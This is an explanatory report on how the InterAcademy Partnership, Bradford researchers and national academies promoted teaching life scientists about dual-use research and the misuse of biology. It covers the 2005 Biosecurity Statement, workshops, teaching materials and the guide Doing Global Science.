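# The InterAcademy Partnership and the teaching of life scientists about the misuse of biology

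## Why did science academies start promoting education about the misuse of biology?

The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) is a worldwide network of science academies, which elect leading researchers as members and advise governments. Examples include the Royal Society in London and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Since 2004, IAP has called for life scientists (biologists, medical and agricultural researchers, and those in related fields) to learn how other people might use their work to cause harm, and what responsibilities to society they have as a result. IAP itself has mostly issued statements and convened meetings. Individual member academies, above all the American one, and a group at the University of Bradford in England did much of the work of writing course material and training teachers.

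### Five terms

Dual-use research is legitimate research whose knowledge, materials or methods could also cause harm. The National Research Council's *Challenges and Opportunities for Education About Dual Use Issues* (2010) describes a well-known case. In 2002 a team made infectious poliovirus by chemical synthesis to study a virus that behaves both as a chemical and as a living thing. Critics called the published method a recipe for terrorists. The researchers agreed that misuse was possible but said a threat would arise only if mass vaccination against polio stopped.

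Biosafety means the practices that protect laboratory workers and the public from accidental infection or release, such as handling a dangerous culture inside a sealed cabinet. Biosecurity here means measures against the theft, misuse or deliberate release of biological agents and knowledge, such as locking the freezer where the culture is stored. According to the National Academies' *The 2nd International Forum on Biosecurity*, French, German, Russian and Chinese have no separate word for biosecurity, and in New Zealand the word refers to keeping out invasive species.

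The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans biological and toxin weapons. A state may keep a pathogen for peaceful purposes, such as testing a vaccine, but only in amounts those purposes could justify. The treaty had 163 member states by August 2010 but no system for checking whether they complied. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union, a member, had run a huge secret biological weapons programme.

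Lessons in the responsible conduct of research teach professional standards, from honesty with data to duties towards society. A typical lesson deals with plagiarism or invented results. In the United States, the two big public funders of science, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, require these lessons for students they support.

### Academies and the treaty

*Science of Mass Destruction* (van der Bruggen, 2009) points out that physicists argued in public about nuclear weapons from the beginning, whereas life scientists had little debate about their part in weapons programmes. The BWC may be part of the reason. After 1972 states could lawfully run only defensive programmes, so few biologists had any reason to know the history or the law, and most thought their work was plainly beneficial.

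The anthrax letters of October 2001 in the United States, and several disputed papers like the one on poliovirus, made that ignorance look like a problem. In October 2003 the National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, released *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report after the committee's chair, the biologist Gerald Fink. According to the National Research Council's *Recognizing the Importance of Education*, the Fink committee held that biologists have "an affirmative moral duty" not to contribute to biological warfare or terrorism. It asked them only to take reasonable steps, and it wanted scientific societies to set up programmes to teach researchers what those steps were.

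Van der Bruggen says this American work inspired IAP's. The network began in 1993 as the InterAcademy Panel on International Issues. It worked mainly through joint statements, drafting a text on a public question, such as population growth in 1994 or human reproductive cloning in 2003, and inviting its members to endorse it. By 2010 it had 106 members and called itself "the Global Network of Science Academies". Now named the InterAcademy Partnership, it has a secretariat for science and health in Trieste and another for policy in Washington.

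IAP works through small groups of members, one of which is the Biosecurity Working Group. IAP traces this group to a 2003 decision of its General Assembly, while the National Academies date it to February 2004, when the executive committee adopted a biosecurity initiative and formed the group. Both are probably right, with the first date marking the decision and the second the founding. Italy's Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei led the group at the start, with the academies of China, Cuba, Nigeria and the United States. The Royal Society joined in September 2004, and later that year the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences became chair. The Polish Academy of Sciences joined and took over as chair in early 2010. IAP formed a new group in 2020, with members from fifteen countries.

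The group's first task arose from the collapse in 2001 of talks on a protocol to the BWC, an addition to the treaty that would have let members verify one another's compliance. In 2002 governments settled for yearly meetings until the next full review of the treaty in 2006. Each meeting would have a set topic, with a session for experts and then one for the member states. The topic for 2005 was codes of conduct for scientists. Van der Bruggen attributes the choice to the search for activities that could save the treaty from "a total crisis".

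The Working Group saw that scientific bodies had something to offer on codes. The International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology, which the United Nations had asked for help with a global code, proposed in December 2003 that IAP collaborate on it. But IAP could not draft a text and collect its members' endorsements by the experts' meeting of June 2005, and the two efforts went separate ways. The Working Group also believed that people follow a code when they feel it is theirs, which happens when it comes from a local or national body they know. So it decided to supply principles and leave others to write the codes.

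A draft was ready for the first International Forum on Biosecurity, which IAP held in Como, Italy, in March 2005 with the International Council for Science (a federation of national science bodies and scientific unions) and the InterAcademy Medical Panel. Just over 50 people from 20 countries attended. The sponsors had ruled out formal conclusions, but participants in a session on codes reviewed the draft, and the drafters revised it. In June the foreign secretary of the Cuban Academy of Sciences presented it to the experts in Geneva, where the chair had broken with custom by inviting scientific organisations to speak as guests.

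The finished Statement on Biosecurity, IAP (2005), has five principles:

1. Awareness. Scientists have an obligation to do no harm. They should consider the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their work, and refuse research that has only harmful ones. A clear conscience does not excuse them from thinking about misuse by others.
2. Safety and security. Those who work with pathogens or toxins should use good, safe and secure laboratory procedures, whether or not the law demands it.
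3. Education and information. Scientists should know, spread and teach the laws, regulations and principles that aim to prevent the misuse of biological research.
4. Accountability. Anyone who learns of a breach of the BWC should raise it with the appropriate people or authorities.
5. Oversight. Those who supervise research, or who judge projects and publications, should promote these principles and act as role models.

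Sources give different dates for the Statement because it was issued in November 2005 and released publicly in December. The text is dated 7 November, and the Australian Academy of Science's *Endorsement—Biosecurity* (2005) is also from November, so members had the Statement by then. The National Academies date the public release to 1 December, just before the treaty's member states met on 5 December. A New Zealand press notice, Scoop's *International Scientists Call To Do No Harm* (2005), gives the release date as "today" on 2 December, possibly because of the time difference.

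Van der Bruggen reports that 69 of IAP's 94 member academies endorsed the Statement, although the list under the text has 68 names and *Scientists urged to safeguard research* (Lipsett, 2005) also gives 68. The chair of the December meeting circulated the Statement to every delegation. Endorsing it required very little of an academy. IAP surveyed its members twice about what they had done next, and van der Bruggen reports that most of those who answered had only put the Statement on their website. Twenty-one of the 94 answered the second survey, in January 2008. Van der Bruggen says that only the Netherlands developed a national code. That seems slightly too harsh, since the survey summary printed with the chapter also lists a code from the Zimbabwean academy and one in preparation by the Senegalese academy.

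The Royal Netherlands Academy, not IAP, wrote the Dutch code of 2007 at the Dutch government's request. The academy sought advice from a focus group of researchers and policymakers, most of whom knew biosafety well but had never considered deliberate misuse. They also worried that new rules would slow research and restrict publication. The academy answered that a code's main purpose was to raise awareness, and it put education first among the code's rules.

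Van der Bruggen asks whether the academies acted because biology had become more dangerous or because politicians had become more worried, and leans towards the second answer. On this view, the political and security communities acted first and drew the scientists in. The order of events mostly supports this. IAP timed the Como forum to the treaty calendar, and the Dutch academy wrote its code because a ministry asked. But planning for the Fink report started before the attacks of September 2001, and the geneticist and molecular biologist Matthew Meselson had warned the US academy in May 2000 that every major technology so far had been used for hostile purposes.

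The size of the danger was disputed throughout. Some sceptics argued that terrorists could already find all the pathogens they wanted in nature, so advanced research added little. Others pointed out that making a weapon takes practical know-how that people can't get from a journal article. Dutch analysts rated a biological attack as unlikely but potentially very damaging. Teaching is a fairly cheap response to such a risk, and it obstructs research less than bans or secrecy would. I think this partly explains why bodies that disagreed about the threat could still agree on education.

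### From codes to teaching

A code of conduct cannot help scientists who have never heard that biology can be misused. It also cannot stop a determined criminal, and defenders of codes did not claim that it would. They valued codes as a sign of commitment and as a teaching tool. Education had also long been on the agenda of the Biological Weapons Convention, though it was neglected. As early as 1986, the member states had called for textbooks and courses to cover the ban on biological weapons.

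Education was not one of the three main topics at the first International Forum on Biosecurity, in Como, but it received much more attention at the second, held in Budapest from 30 March to 2 April 2008. IAP, the InterAcademy Medical Panel and three international unions of biologists sponsored the Budapest forum, the Hungarian Academy of Sciences hosted it, and more than 80 people from 31 countries took part. The working group on a "culture of responsibility" spent most of its time on education, and the groups on research oversight and on scientific advice also recommended it. Van der Bruggen reports that one group wanted IAP to set up a task force to develop a clearinghouse for teaching materials.

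In December of that year the BWC's members met to discuss two topics, which UN Geneva's *Refinement, Structure and Focus* (2008) lists as biosafety and biosecurity measures, and "oversight, education, awareness raising" together with codes of conduct. The United States representative told the meeting that education about misuse should be "a mandatory aspect of graduate education in the life sciences" and asked it to urge governments in that direction. The member states adopted a weaker final report, by consensus according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In it they "noted" that formal requirements for seminars, modules or courses, "including possible mandatory components", could help to raise awareness.

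They were more definite about what good teaching would contain. It should explain the risks of misuse and the moral duties of those who work in biology, and give guidance on which activities might break the treaty or national law. It should reach senior scientists as well as students, and it would need accessible materials and train-the-trainer courses, which prepare teachers to teach a subject. None of this was binding on governments, but it gave the academies a list to work from.

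### The Warsaw workshop

At the 2008 treaty meetings, the US State Department also announced that it would support an international workshop on teaching life scientists about the misuse of biology. The department had asked IAP to organise the workshop and paid for it through its Biosecurity Engagement Program, which funds the safe and secure handling of dangerous biological materials abroad. IAP covered travel for participants from developing countries. The Polish Academy of Sciences hosted the workshop in Warsaw in November 2009, and two of the unions from Budapest, for biochemistry and for microbiology, joined as partners. More than 60 people from almost 30 countries came, including working biologists, ethicists, security specialists and, unusually for a meeting on weapons, experts on how students learn.

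The National Research Council appointed a committee of ten, six of them from outside the United States. This committee, not IAP, was solely responsible for the report and its recommendations. Surveys of university courses, prepared for the meeting, suggested that very few students heard anything about dual use, and the committee concluded that every life scientist should learn about it.

Participants thought dual use should be taught within biosafety training, bioethics, responsible conduct of research and ordinary biology lectures, with new courses only for specialists. Biosafety training reaches the people whose skills are most relevant to misuse, and in developing countries it fits with existing efforts to raise laboratory standards. Ethics courses are less targeted, but more students take them. Participants also thought that biologists would be more receptive if security were presented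 as one of a scientist's ordinary responsibilities.

The committee recommended active learning, in which students work through cases, play roles and argue. Much existing training had them click through slides, take a quiz and print a certificate. One participant described the World Health Organization's older course for biosafety trainers as "death by PowerPoint". People who had taught with real cases and plausible fictional ones said that both held students' attention, while fewer students were interested in formal legal and regulatory structures. Most of the available cases came from American laboratories and referred to American law, and the committee asked for examples from plant and animal research and from other parts of the world.

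The committee also recommended an open online repository of materials in many languages, which teachers could adapt and comment on. It wanted scientific bodies rather than governments to run the repository, and some participants had argued that biologists would trust a science site more than a security one. Governments would still have to help pay for local teaching. The committee also proposed building networks of teachers through train-the-trainer courses, so that graduates could keep supporting one another. Bradford's free lecture set and the US academy's regional teaching institutes, described in later sections, belong to this part of the plan.

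Teaching about dual use faced serious obstacles. Most life scientists had never heard of it, so few saw a need to add it to the curriculum, and the next generation would therefore not hear of it either. For the same reason, there were hardly any qualified teachers. Dual use also had to compete for space in crowded curricula with mathematics, computing and physical science, which biologists increasingly need. At research universities, lecturers often got little reward for good teaching, and supervisors let students know that anything beyond their own project was a distraction. Some participants feared that too much talk of weapons would put young people off biology.

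Money was also short. Private foundations had paid for much of the best earlier work on dual use, but by 2010 only Britain's Wellcome Trust was still funding such work, and no major American foundation had a programme on it.

Participants disagreed about whether governments should make the teaching compulsory. Supporters thought that only a mandate would overcome so many barriers at once. Some opponents disliked such mandates in general, while others doubted that universities could comply when they lacked teachers and materials. In countries such as Switzerland, where local authorities control education, a national mandate might have no effect. By contrast, one participant would have needed formal permission from the ministry of education even to bring up dual use in class.

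## What did Bradford and the academies produce for teachers, and how were teachers trained?

### The seminars of Dando and Rappert

Five years before the Warsaw workshop, two British academics had begun visiting biologists' departments to discuss the subject. Malcolm Dando, a biologist by training, worked on arms control at the University of Bradford, and Brian Rappert was a sociologist at the University of Exeter. Their interviews in 2002 and 2003 had suggested that few British life scientists knew about dual use, so people might misunderstand a questionnaire or feel accused by it. They instead designed a seminar in which scientists would debate the subject with one another, with the discussion recorded on tape.

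Dando and Rappert ran the first 25 seminars between October 2004 and May 2005 with money from Britain's Economic and Social Research Council, and describe them in *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences* (2005). All but one took place in the United Kingdom. They used the weekly slot that most university departments keep for seminars, so the audience always included staff and postgraduates who did laboratory work. Usually fewer than forty people came.

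The speakers showed a slide, asked a question about it and tried to let everyone who wanted to speak do so before moving on. Their main case was the mousepox experiment, in which Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile altered the mousepox virus and unexpectedly made it so deadly that it killed even some vaccinated mice. The speakers asked whether the result should have appeared in the *Journal of Virology*, whether it should have appeared in *New Scientist*, which the general public reads, and whether the researchers should have done the experiment at all if they had foreseen the danger. Later slides dealt with national oversight committees and codes of conduct, but participants argued so much over the first questions that the speakers rarely got through more than ten slides in an hour.

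Participants constantly said that limits were futile because if one team did not do an experiment, another would. Dando and Rappert had planned to move from the synthetic poliovirus to the effort to recreate the 1918 influenza virus, to find the point at which people began to worry. But people who thought all of it inevitable found the second case no more troubling than the first, and the speakers dropped both slides. They then challenged this view directly with a slide comparing the small sums spent on many tropical diseases with the money newly available for likely weapon agents, but this tended to end the conversation. They had more success when they waited for someone to mention funding and then asked how science could be inevitable if funders decide which science gets done.

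They also noticed that some participants thought publication made a method available to everyone, while others thought nobody could repeat an experiment from a journal article. When both claims came up in the same seminar, the speakers contrasted them. The seminars were meant for research and to raise awareness, but they also became a long trial of how to teach this subject to people who had not asked to learn it.

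The pair went on to other European countries, South Africa and the United States. *In-Depth Implementation of the BTWC*, by Rappert, Chevrier and Dando, describes two online teaching aids that came out of the series: a webcast of a seminar at the New York Academy of Sciences and a role-play exercise.

Counts of the whole series differ. IDSA (2024), an Indian defence research institute, gives 90 seminars in 13 countries and dates them to 2005. They do not seem to have all taken place that year, since the series began in 2004 and was still almost entirely British in May 2005. Dando's curriculum vitae, on the website of the World Federation for Culture Collections (WFCC), gives over 2,500 people in 13 countries "to date". A higher total of more than 130 seminars in 15 countries also circulates. The series probably kept growing after the first count, and later writers repeated whichever figure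 they had found.

### The Educational Module Resource

A seminar of this kind required Dando or Rappert to be present, so Bradford produced the Educational Module Resource (EMR) to help biology lecturers teach the subject themselves. It has 21 lectures on biosecurity and dual use, with notes for the lecturer and links to the references and videos.

The University of Bradford's *Educational Module Resources (EMR)* lists Bradford's own Disarmament Research Centre, Japan's National Defence Medical College and Italy's Landau Network-Centro Volta as its makers. IAP is not listed, and nothing suggests that it wrote or paid for any of the lectures. IAP's contribution was to give Bradford's teaching work an audience at the Warsaw workshop.

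The EMR probably dates from around 2009 or 2010. The National Research Council reports that the same three partners and Exeter had recently surveyed university courses in several countries to see what biosecurity teaching existed and what was missing, and a free set of lectures would be a natural next step.

The EMR's makers insist that it is a resource, not a teaching module. They thought no single course could suit every university, so they expect lecturers to cut and adapt the material, and to turn it into seminars or role plays if they prefer. This also avoids the problem of crowded curricula, since many biology departments could find an hour for the material but very few could fit in 21 new lectures.

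Suppose a virology lecturer has that hour. She reads the introductory lecture first, as the makers ask, and picks the lecture closest to her subject. Using the notes, she cuts it to twenty minutes and replaces a foreign example with one her students know. She assigns one of the linked papers as reading and spends the rest of the hour discussing a question like those Dando and Rappert asked, perhaps whether a journal should have published a certain method. A colleague who teaches bioethics could turn the same lecture into a role play between a researcher, an editor and a government official.

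All this required lecturers who knew enough to choose well, and few did, so Bradford also offered online train-the-trainer teaching. It was running by November 2009, when the Warsaw participants discussed it as an example of material that drew on research into how people learn. IDSA calls Bradford's course the first online course in biosecurity.

### A textbook and a handbook

In August 2014 Bradford won a grant for a larger project. The governments of Canada and the United Kingdom paid for it under the Global Partnership, an international programme against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, according to the University of Bradford's *Preventing Biological Threats* web page. The British share came from the Ministry of Defence.

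The first product was *Preventing Biological Threats* (Whitby, Novossiolova and colleagues, 2015), a free textbook of 21 chapters. It covers the history of the threat, the treaty, police work, and biosecurity in Denmark, Jordan, South Africa and Canada. Many of its authors were practitioners, including FBI staff and a former policeman who headed Interpol's bioterrorism unit. Two staff members of the US academies wrote a chapter on IAP as a case study, but IAP did not publish the book. The grant also included money for an Arabic translation, and Princess Sumaya of Jordan, who wrote the foreword, hoped that universities in the Middle East would use the book.

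*Biological Security Education Handbook* (Novossiolova, 2016), a companion to the textbook, came out a month later with ready-made exercises for each of its chapters. The exercises use Team-Based Learning, in which students take a short test alone, retake it as a team and then solve problems together.

### One Team-Based Learning session

Tatyana Novossiolova, who wrote the handbook, also describes a seminar in the textbook. Bradford ran it in November 2012 with the Landau Network-Centro Volta and colleagues from the universities of Turin and Coimbra. It lasted about three hours, and thirty people came, mostly students of the life sciences, international relations, engineering and law. The organisers formed four teams of mixed disciplines and put the tutors and two biosecurity experts in a fifth.

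A week earlier, everyone had received short summaries of two American reports, including the Fink report, and a short article on how to reform lessons in the responsible conduct of research.

The session opened with a closed-book quiz of five multiple-choice questions, which participants had 15 minutes to answer individually. For one question, they had to choose the best definition of the dual-use dilemma. The right answer was legitimate research that others could misuse. A tempting wrong answer was research with both civilian and military applications, which is what "dual use" means in many other fields. The teams then had another 15 minutes to take the same quiz together, so members who disagreed had to explain their answers. The tutors compared the two sets of results and spent up to ten minutes on whatever people had found difficult.

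The teams then considered a simplified version of a real controversy. In 2011 a Dutch team announced that it had made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible between mammals. An American advisory board first asked for the methods to be left out of the published paper, but later changed its mind. Each team had 20 minutes to choose from a list the best way to handle such a case. It could decide, for instance, that the full paper should have been published immediately, that the media were to blame for the long dispute, that the scientists should have weighed the risks when they first conceived the experiment, or that they should never have done it. All the teams held up a card at the same time, so that none could copy another, and then defended their choices.

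In the last exercise, each team had 25 minutes to design a poster that would alert other scientists to dual use. The teams voted for the best, and the organisers offered to turn the two winning designs into full-size posters for possible display at a BWC meeting in Geneva. The session ended with a discussion of the seminar and a short questionnaire.

The quiz in the first half of the session mainly checks whether people have done the reading, because several wrong answers are easy to spot (one says that the dual-use dilemma raises no security concerns). The bird flu exercise in the second half is much more demanding. But its text steers people towards the options about earlier risk assessment by saying that the scientists were "utterly unaware" of the security, ethical and legal concerns. Novossiolova warns that the scenario is not a factual account, and teachers who use it would do well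 to repeat the warning.

The handbook uses this experience to set out a routine of about two hours. Novossiolova advises making teams of five to seven people as varied as possible, without groups of friends. She also advises having a second tutor for classes of more than thirty. After the quiz, students may appeal against a question or its official answer if they can give reasons. The problem exercises are designed so that no option stands out as the only correct one, and students' reasons matter more than their choice.

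She lists ten events between 2012 and 2015 that used all or part of the format, with a little over 500 participants altogether. Six took place in Georgia, Moldova, Ukraine and Tajikistan, and four of the ten were part of a European Union project on dual-use awareness. The smallest had 22 students in Zarqa, Jordan, and the largest had 100 researchers, laboratory specialists and epidemiologists in Chisinau, Moldova.

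### Institutes for university teachers

The Warsaw workshop led more directly to another kind of training. The US National Academy of Sciences, an IAP member, planned a two-year project to build a network of university teachers who could teach about dual use, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Research in the Life Sciences with Dual Use Potential*. The academy, not IAP, then ran a series of teaching institutes abroad with grants from the US State Department.

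Lida Anestidou and Jay Labov, both on the academy's staff, describe the institutes in the textbook. The academy modelled the institutes on summer courses it had long held for American university teachers.

| Place | Where the participants taught |
|---|---|
| Aqaba, Jordan (September 2012) | Algeria, Egypt, Jordan, Libya, Yemen |
| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | India, Malaysia, Pakistan |
| Trieste, Italy | Egypt, Iraq, Lebanon, Morocco, Yemen |
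| Istanbul, Turkey | Iraq, Libya, Morocco, Turkey |

Each institute ran for about 50 hours over five and a half days. It covered the responsible conduct of science as a whole, including invented data, plagiarism, authorship and research on people and animals, so only part of the week dealt with dual use. This broad scope followed the advice from Warsaw to teach misuse as one of a scientist's ordinary responsibilities.

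The organisers taught by the methods they wanted participants to adopt. In a session on research ethics, for example, participants might vote on a question with handheld clickers, argue about it with their neighbours and vote again, so that everyone could see how opinion had moved. Other sessions used role play or had people draw maps of how concepts connect. On most afternoons participants worked in small groups, each with a facilitator who had spent the day before the institute in training. Each group designed a unit that its members could teach at home, with activities and a way of testing what students had learnt. It then presented the unit to the whole institute for criticism by the other participants and the organisers.

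A survey after the Aqaba institute showed that the range of topics had been too wide for people new to many of them. Many participants also did not know the teaching methods, and working in English was hard. The organisers cut the five case studies to two, the South Korean scientist Woo Suk Hwang's fraudulent stem cell research and the bird flu experiments. They also added an evening showing of *Contagion*, a feature film about a pandemic. The next morning participants played the World Health Organization, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the media and the public, and told one another what they needed.

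Anestidou and Labov report that participants were eager to use the methods with colleagues and students, but call the evidence for this limited. Even eager participants may return to departments that have no room for the unit.

By the end of 2014, Pakistan's national academy had held workshops and developed curricula with universities throughout the country, according to the textbook's chapter on IAP. The chapter presents this as the academy's own project and an example of what a member of IAP's Biosecurity Working Group could do in its own country.

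### The Trieste workshop and later training

IAP helped organise a workshop in Trieste from 4 to 8 March 2024. Its partners were the BWC's Implementation Support Unit (the treaty's small office within the UN), the International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology, and TWAS, the World Academy of Sciences, which promotes science in developing countries. Norway and Finland funded the workshop. More than 850 people applied, according to IAP's *Reducing Biological Risks by Promoting the Peaceful Use of Biology*.

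TWAS's *Biosecurity* says that 18 early-career researchers from low- and middle-income countries attended, while UNODA's *Experts from developing countries gather in Trieste to learn about science diplomacy* (2024) says 14. UNODA counts seven women among its 14, but TWAS counts only six among its 18, so extra guests cannot explain the gap and at least one of the counts must be wrong.

The first two days dealt with science diplomacy, the use of scientific advice in relations between states. On the first day, participants acted out a pangolin smuggling case that depended on DNA evidence. On the second, the Support Unit gave them a scenario involving a disease outbreak of unknown origin and asked them to plan a response under the BWC. Three days of laboratory training followed at the genetic engineering centre. The workshop trained researchers rather than teachers, and spent more of the week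 on laboratory work than on misuse.

IAP's share of the work is hard to measure. TWAS's article describes IAP as one of its partners. *Biosecurity*, the version on IAP's website, adds IAP to the opening sentence as a co-organiser. One of the speakers, Peter McGrath, held posts at both organisations. IAP's co-president, Masresha Fetene, said IAP took part because of its record in promoting responsible research.

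In 2025 and 2026 IAP seems mostly to have supported and publicised others' work. It co-sponsored a competition for young biosecurity researchers that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, launched in March 2025. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Joins as Co-Sponsor of the 2025 Next Generation for Biosecurity Competition* (2025) lists IAP's tasks as publicising the competition and helping to judge the papers. IAP also publicised a World Health Organization online course on dual-use research.

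Training in Trieste continued, apparently without IAP as an organiser. UNODA's *Training Course on Pathogen Detection and Biosecurity* reports that the Support Unit and the genetic engineering centre held a course there in February 2026 for scientists from Central Asia and Mongolia. IAP's *2026 BWC Training in Pathogen Detection and Biosecurity* advertises another course from the same organisers for May 2026, with up to 15 sponsored places. Its programme includes dual-use research, diagnostics and genome analysis.

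### The International Biological Security Education Network

Dando has continued to work on biosecurity education at London Metropolitan University. Its Biological Security Research Centre conceived the International Biological Security Education Network in 2022, after that year's BWC review conference. Like the EMR, the network is meant to let teachers in different places share and adapt material cheaply, but it offers a wider range of material, which now includes cartoons and interactive lessons for secondary schools.

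The International Biological Security Education Network's *5th Quarterly Newsletter* (2025) reports a talk by Dando on the centenary of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The centre's director, Lijun Shang, had attended workshops on the biosecurity risks of AI and was preparing a workshop in London on what advanced science and technology mean for biosecurity and education.

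The network also wants a role in the treaty's own institutions. By July 2025 the chair of a BWC working group had proposed that the Support Unit establish an international biosecurity education network, and the London centre was planning an event in Geneva that August to gain governments' support. Funding remained a difficulty. The newsletter's main example of success, a fellowship that had reached over 120 young scientists from 49 countries since 2019, belongs to the Support Unit and depends on European Union funding.

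## What does the guide Doing Global Science tell researchers about misuse?

The US academy's institutes taught dual use as one topic within responsible research. IAP did the same in its guide for researchers, *Doing Global Science* (Nath, Winnacker and colleagues, 2016).

### From policy report to guide

The guide came out of a project on research integrity that IAP began in 2011 with the InterAcademy Council, which science academies had founded in 2000 to advise governments and international organisations. The two bodies, which have since merged, appointed a committee of eight people from eight countries. Its chairs were Indira Nath, a former head of biotechnology at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences, and Ernst-Ludwig Winnacker, an emeritus professor at the University of Munich.

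The committee first wrote a policy report, the InterAcademy Council's *Responsible Conduct in the Global Research Enterprise* (2012). Most of it concerns fraud, plagiarism, peer review and authorship. Misuse takes up about a page, including a box on the bird flu experiments. The committee recommended that researchers "bear in mind the possible consequences of their work, including harmful consequences" when they plan a project. The box wrongly dates the American advisory board's change of mind to March 2011 instead of March 2012.

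According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *World Science Academies Release Report to Promote Research Integrity*, the committee thought mentoring and education mattered more than procedures for punishing offenders. Teaching material was therefore the next step, and under the project's terms of reference it was to cover how to avoid misuse.

The same eight people wrote the guide. The US State Department, which had paid for the Warsaw workshop, helped fund it, as did the US academy and IAP. One of the outside reviewers, Sergio Pastrana of the Cuban academy, belonged to IAP's Biosecurity Working Group. The InterAcademy Partnership announced the book on 11 February 2016 in *Global Academies Release New Guide to the Responsible Conduct of Scientific Research*, with printed copies from Princeton University Press and a free version online. In a later notice, *IAP's Doing Global Science*, the Partnership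 also offered a free Arabic version and promised a Chinese one for 2020.

The committee wrote mainly for students and new researchers, but also for experienced researchers, research administrators, funders and policymakers. The book covers the social sciences and humanities as well as the natural sciences. Its even-numbered chapters follow a project from planning to publication and public advice, while the odd-numbered chapters cover wider matters such as misuse, duties to society and international collaboration. Boxes describe real cases or present invented ones for discussion. The committee kept the text short enough for a single workshop.

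### The chapter on misuse

The chapter on preventing misuse takes up nine of the book's roughly 110 pages. The committee begins by acknowledging that nobody can expect researchers to foresee every use of their results. Nuclear weapons, for example, grew out of basic research on subatomic particles. The committee still thinks researchers must try, because they know things about the nature and purpose of their work that nobody else knows, and because society pays for research expecting to benefit.

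Researchers should therefore discuss a project's possible consequences, including harmful ones, before it starts. This goes further than the 2012 wording, since a scientist can bear something in mind without mentioning it to a colleague who might see the danger more clearly.

The committee's model is the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, where biologists spent four days discussing experiments that combined genetic material from different organisms. They largely agreed on how to do such work safely and which experiments to postpone. The conference is a good example of scientists taking the lead, but it fits the chapter imperfectly because the biologists were worried about accidents rather than deliberate misuse. Agreeing on laboratory precautions is probably easier than agreeing on what to do about someone who might use a published paper to cause harm.

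The chapter on international work adds that partners should discuss dual-use technologies before they begin, and that researchers and institutions should vet collaborators and students as well as they can. Its cautionary example is A. Q. Khan, who studied and worked in Europe before he led Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme and helped spread the technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran. But the committee admits it may be impossible to predict what a young researcher will do decades later, and wants institutions to balance caution with academic freedom.

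Most of the risks the chapter discusses are biological. The committee argues that nuclear weapons need an extensive infrastructure, whereas a small group, or even one trained person with access to the right facilities, could produce some biological agents. It cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that killed thirteen people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995 and also experimented with biological agents. Its other example is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The FBI blamed an American biodefence researcher who had killed himself, though the committee notes that some questions remain. If the FBI was right, the attacker worked in a well-equipped laboratory, where his colleagues had the best chance of noticing the danger.

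An important duty during a project is to speak up. The committee repeats the principle from IAP's 2005 Statement that scientists who learn of a breach of the BWC should tell the appropriate people, but does not say who they are. Its practical advice on raising concerns comes three chapters later and mainly deals with fraud and plagiarism. There the committee says that researchers should know their institution's procedure and can often start by talking to someone in their own group. A student who suspected a colleague of making something dangerous would have to combine the advice in the two chapters herself, and an office that handles plagiarism may not know what to do with her suspicion.

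The committee asks institutions to train all researchers, staff and students in responsible practice, to investigate complaints confidentially and to protect those who make them. It wants researchers to learn about dual use early in their training. The misuse chapter has few other recommendations for institutions, but it gives examples for them to follow. Besides the Dutch code, it mentions the Science Council of Japan, which decided in January 2013 to include dual use in its code, and the Indonesian academy, which was preparing a code with Dutch help. It also lists free teaching material, including Bradford's EMR, by then available in nine languages, and a shorter Bradford series of five lectures for each of twenty countries.

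### Deciding what to publish

The committee generally wants researchers to share their data and methods. It accepts that national security can justify withholding some data, and says researchers should then be ready to explain why. Reviewers or special panels may have to judge whether the benefits of publishing a dual-use result outweigh the risks, but the committee gives them no criteria for deciding.

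The guide describes cases that ended differently. The bird flu papers eventually appeared in *Science* and *Nature*. In 2013 American scientists discovered a new strain of botulinum toxin that had no available treatment. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed to publish the discovery without the genetic sequence while others looked for an antidote.

The committee also takes no side in the wider dispute over gain-of-function experiments, which make an infectious agent more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts. The US government paused new funding for such work in 2014, after two incidents in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention mishandled infectious agents. The committee asks how funders could examine the risks more thoroughly at the proposal stage. Earlier review would be better because, once a paper reaches a journal, the result exists and several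 people already know the method.

### A permit and a rare fish

The guide has discussion scenarios on plagiarism, authorship and conflicts of interest, but none on misuse. The closest is in the chapter on duties to society. In it, a doctoral student has waited months for a permit to collect samples of an endangered fish in another country's national park. During a dive, the student sees a different rare species that a colleague at home would like to sample, but the permit does not cover it. The committee asks what the student should do, and whether it would be acceptable to take the sample and tell the park authorities later.

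It suggests that a class discuss such cases by listing the people affected, what each of them wants, and the consequences of each possible action. The people affected here include the colleague, the park authorities, the local communities and any foreign researchers who will need permits in future. Taking the fish would please the colleague and might never be discovered, but it would break the law and could lead the authorities to refuse the next applicant. Telling the authorities afterwards would leave them nothing to decide. The student could instead photograph the fish, record its location and let the colleague apply for a permit.

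The committee gives no official answer, though the text around the scenario says researchers should not ignore permissions. It also describes what scientists can do about a bad rule. In Colombia, a research programme on butterflies would have needed permits from more than sixty communities. Colombian scientists spent several years persuading policymakers to simplify the system, and the government did so in 2013.

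A teacher could use the same method to teach about dual use. Suppose the student had instead found by accident that planned experiments might make an animal virus more dangerous. The people affected would include vaccine researchers who could use the result, a supervisor who wants a paper, and the potential victims of an attack. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research*, an article on Latin America, suggests a useful question for this case: could a different approach bring similar benefits at less risk? This case is harder than the diver's because the virus researcher may have no equivalent of the diver's permit, which says what is allowed, and would first have to find out which rules apply.

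### Responsibility or security?

Jo Husbands, a scholar at the US National Academies, has argued for teaching about misuse the way the guide does. Husbands (2014), in *Responsibilities or requirements*, writes that diplomats and security officials naturally begin with what a scientist legally "must" do. The alternative is to begin with what a scientist "should" do by the standards of the profession, and to present preventing misuse as one of those standards.

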